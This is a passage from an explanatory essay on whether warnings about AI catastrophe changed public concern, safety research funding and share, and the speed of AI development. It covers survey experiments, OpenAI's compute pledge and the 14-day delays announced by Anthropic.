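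Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people still considered more likely than catastrophes. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, but this just missed statistical significance after correcting for the many hypotheses tested. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment.

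This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people forget about bias or job losses, at least in the short term. It doesn't show what happens when a minister has to divide a budget or a newspaper has to choose what goes on its front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same point about funding and regulation. The grants of 2015 are a small counterexample, because people gave the money partly out of fear of superintelligence, and it also paid for studies of nearer problems such as AI's economic effects and human control over weapons.

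### Effort, share and speed

The effect on safety research is the easiest of the three to judge. Warnings led directly to the 2015 grants, but these came to roughly $2.3 million a year, less than 2 percent of the lowest current estimate of yearly safety funding. Most of today's money came later, from donors, governments and AI companies. Some of these funders presumably acted because of the warnings, but nobody has measured how many.

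It is much harder to show that warnings changed safety's share of the research effort. Safety's share of conference papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, and the warnings of 2023 fall in the middle of that period. But language models also became good enough to study in those years, which would have attracted researchers anyway. OpenAI made the most direct promise to change the share inside a company when it pledged 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team, five weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

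The pause letter did not bring about the pause it asked for, and the world's AI computing capacity has more than tripled each year since 2022. Amodei's call is the first to have led a frontier company to announce a delay. But Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day waits would postpone the most important capabilities by only two to four weeks, even if the company kept them up throughout.

Other changes can easily outweigh a delay of that size. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before. The essay was less than eight weeks old, so the finding probably mostly reflects the acceleration that had already alarmed Amodei. But if a company stopped for four weeks and then worked at twice last year's speed, just over eight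 weeks after the stop began it would be further along than if it had kept to last year's pace throughout.
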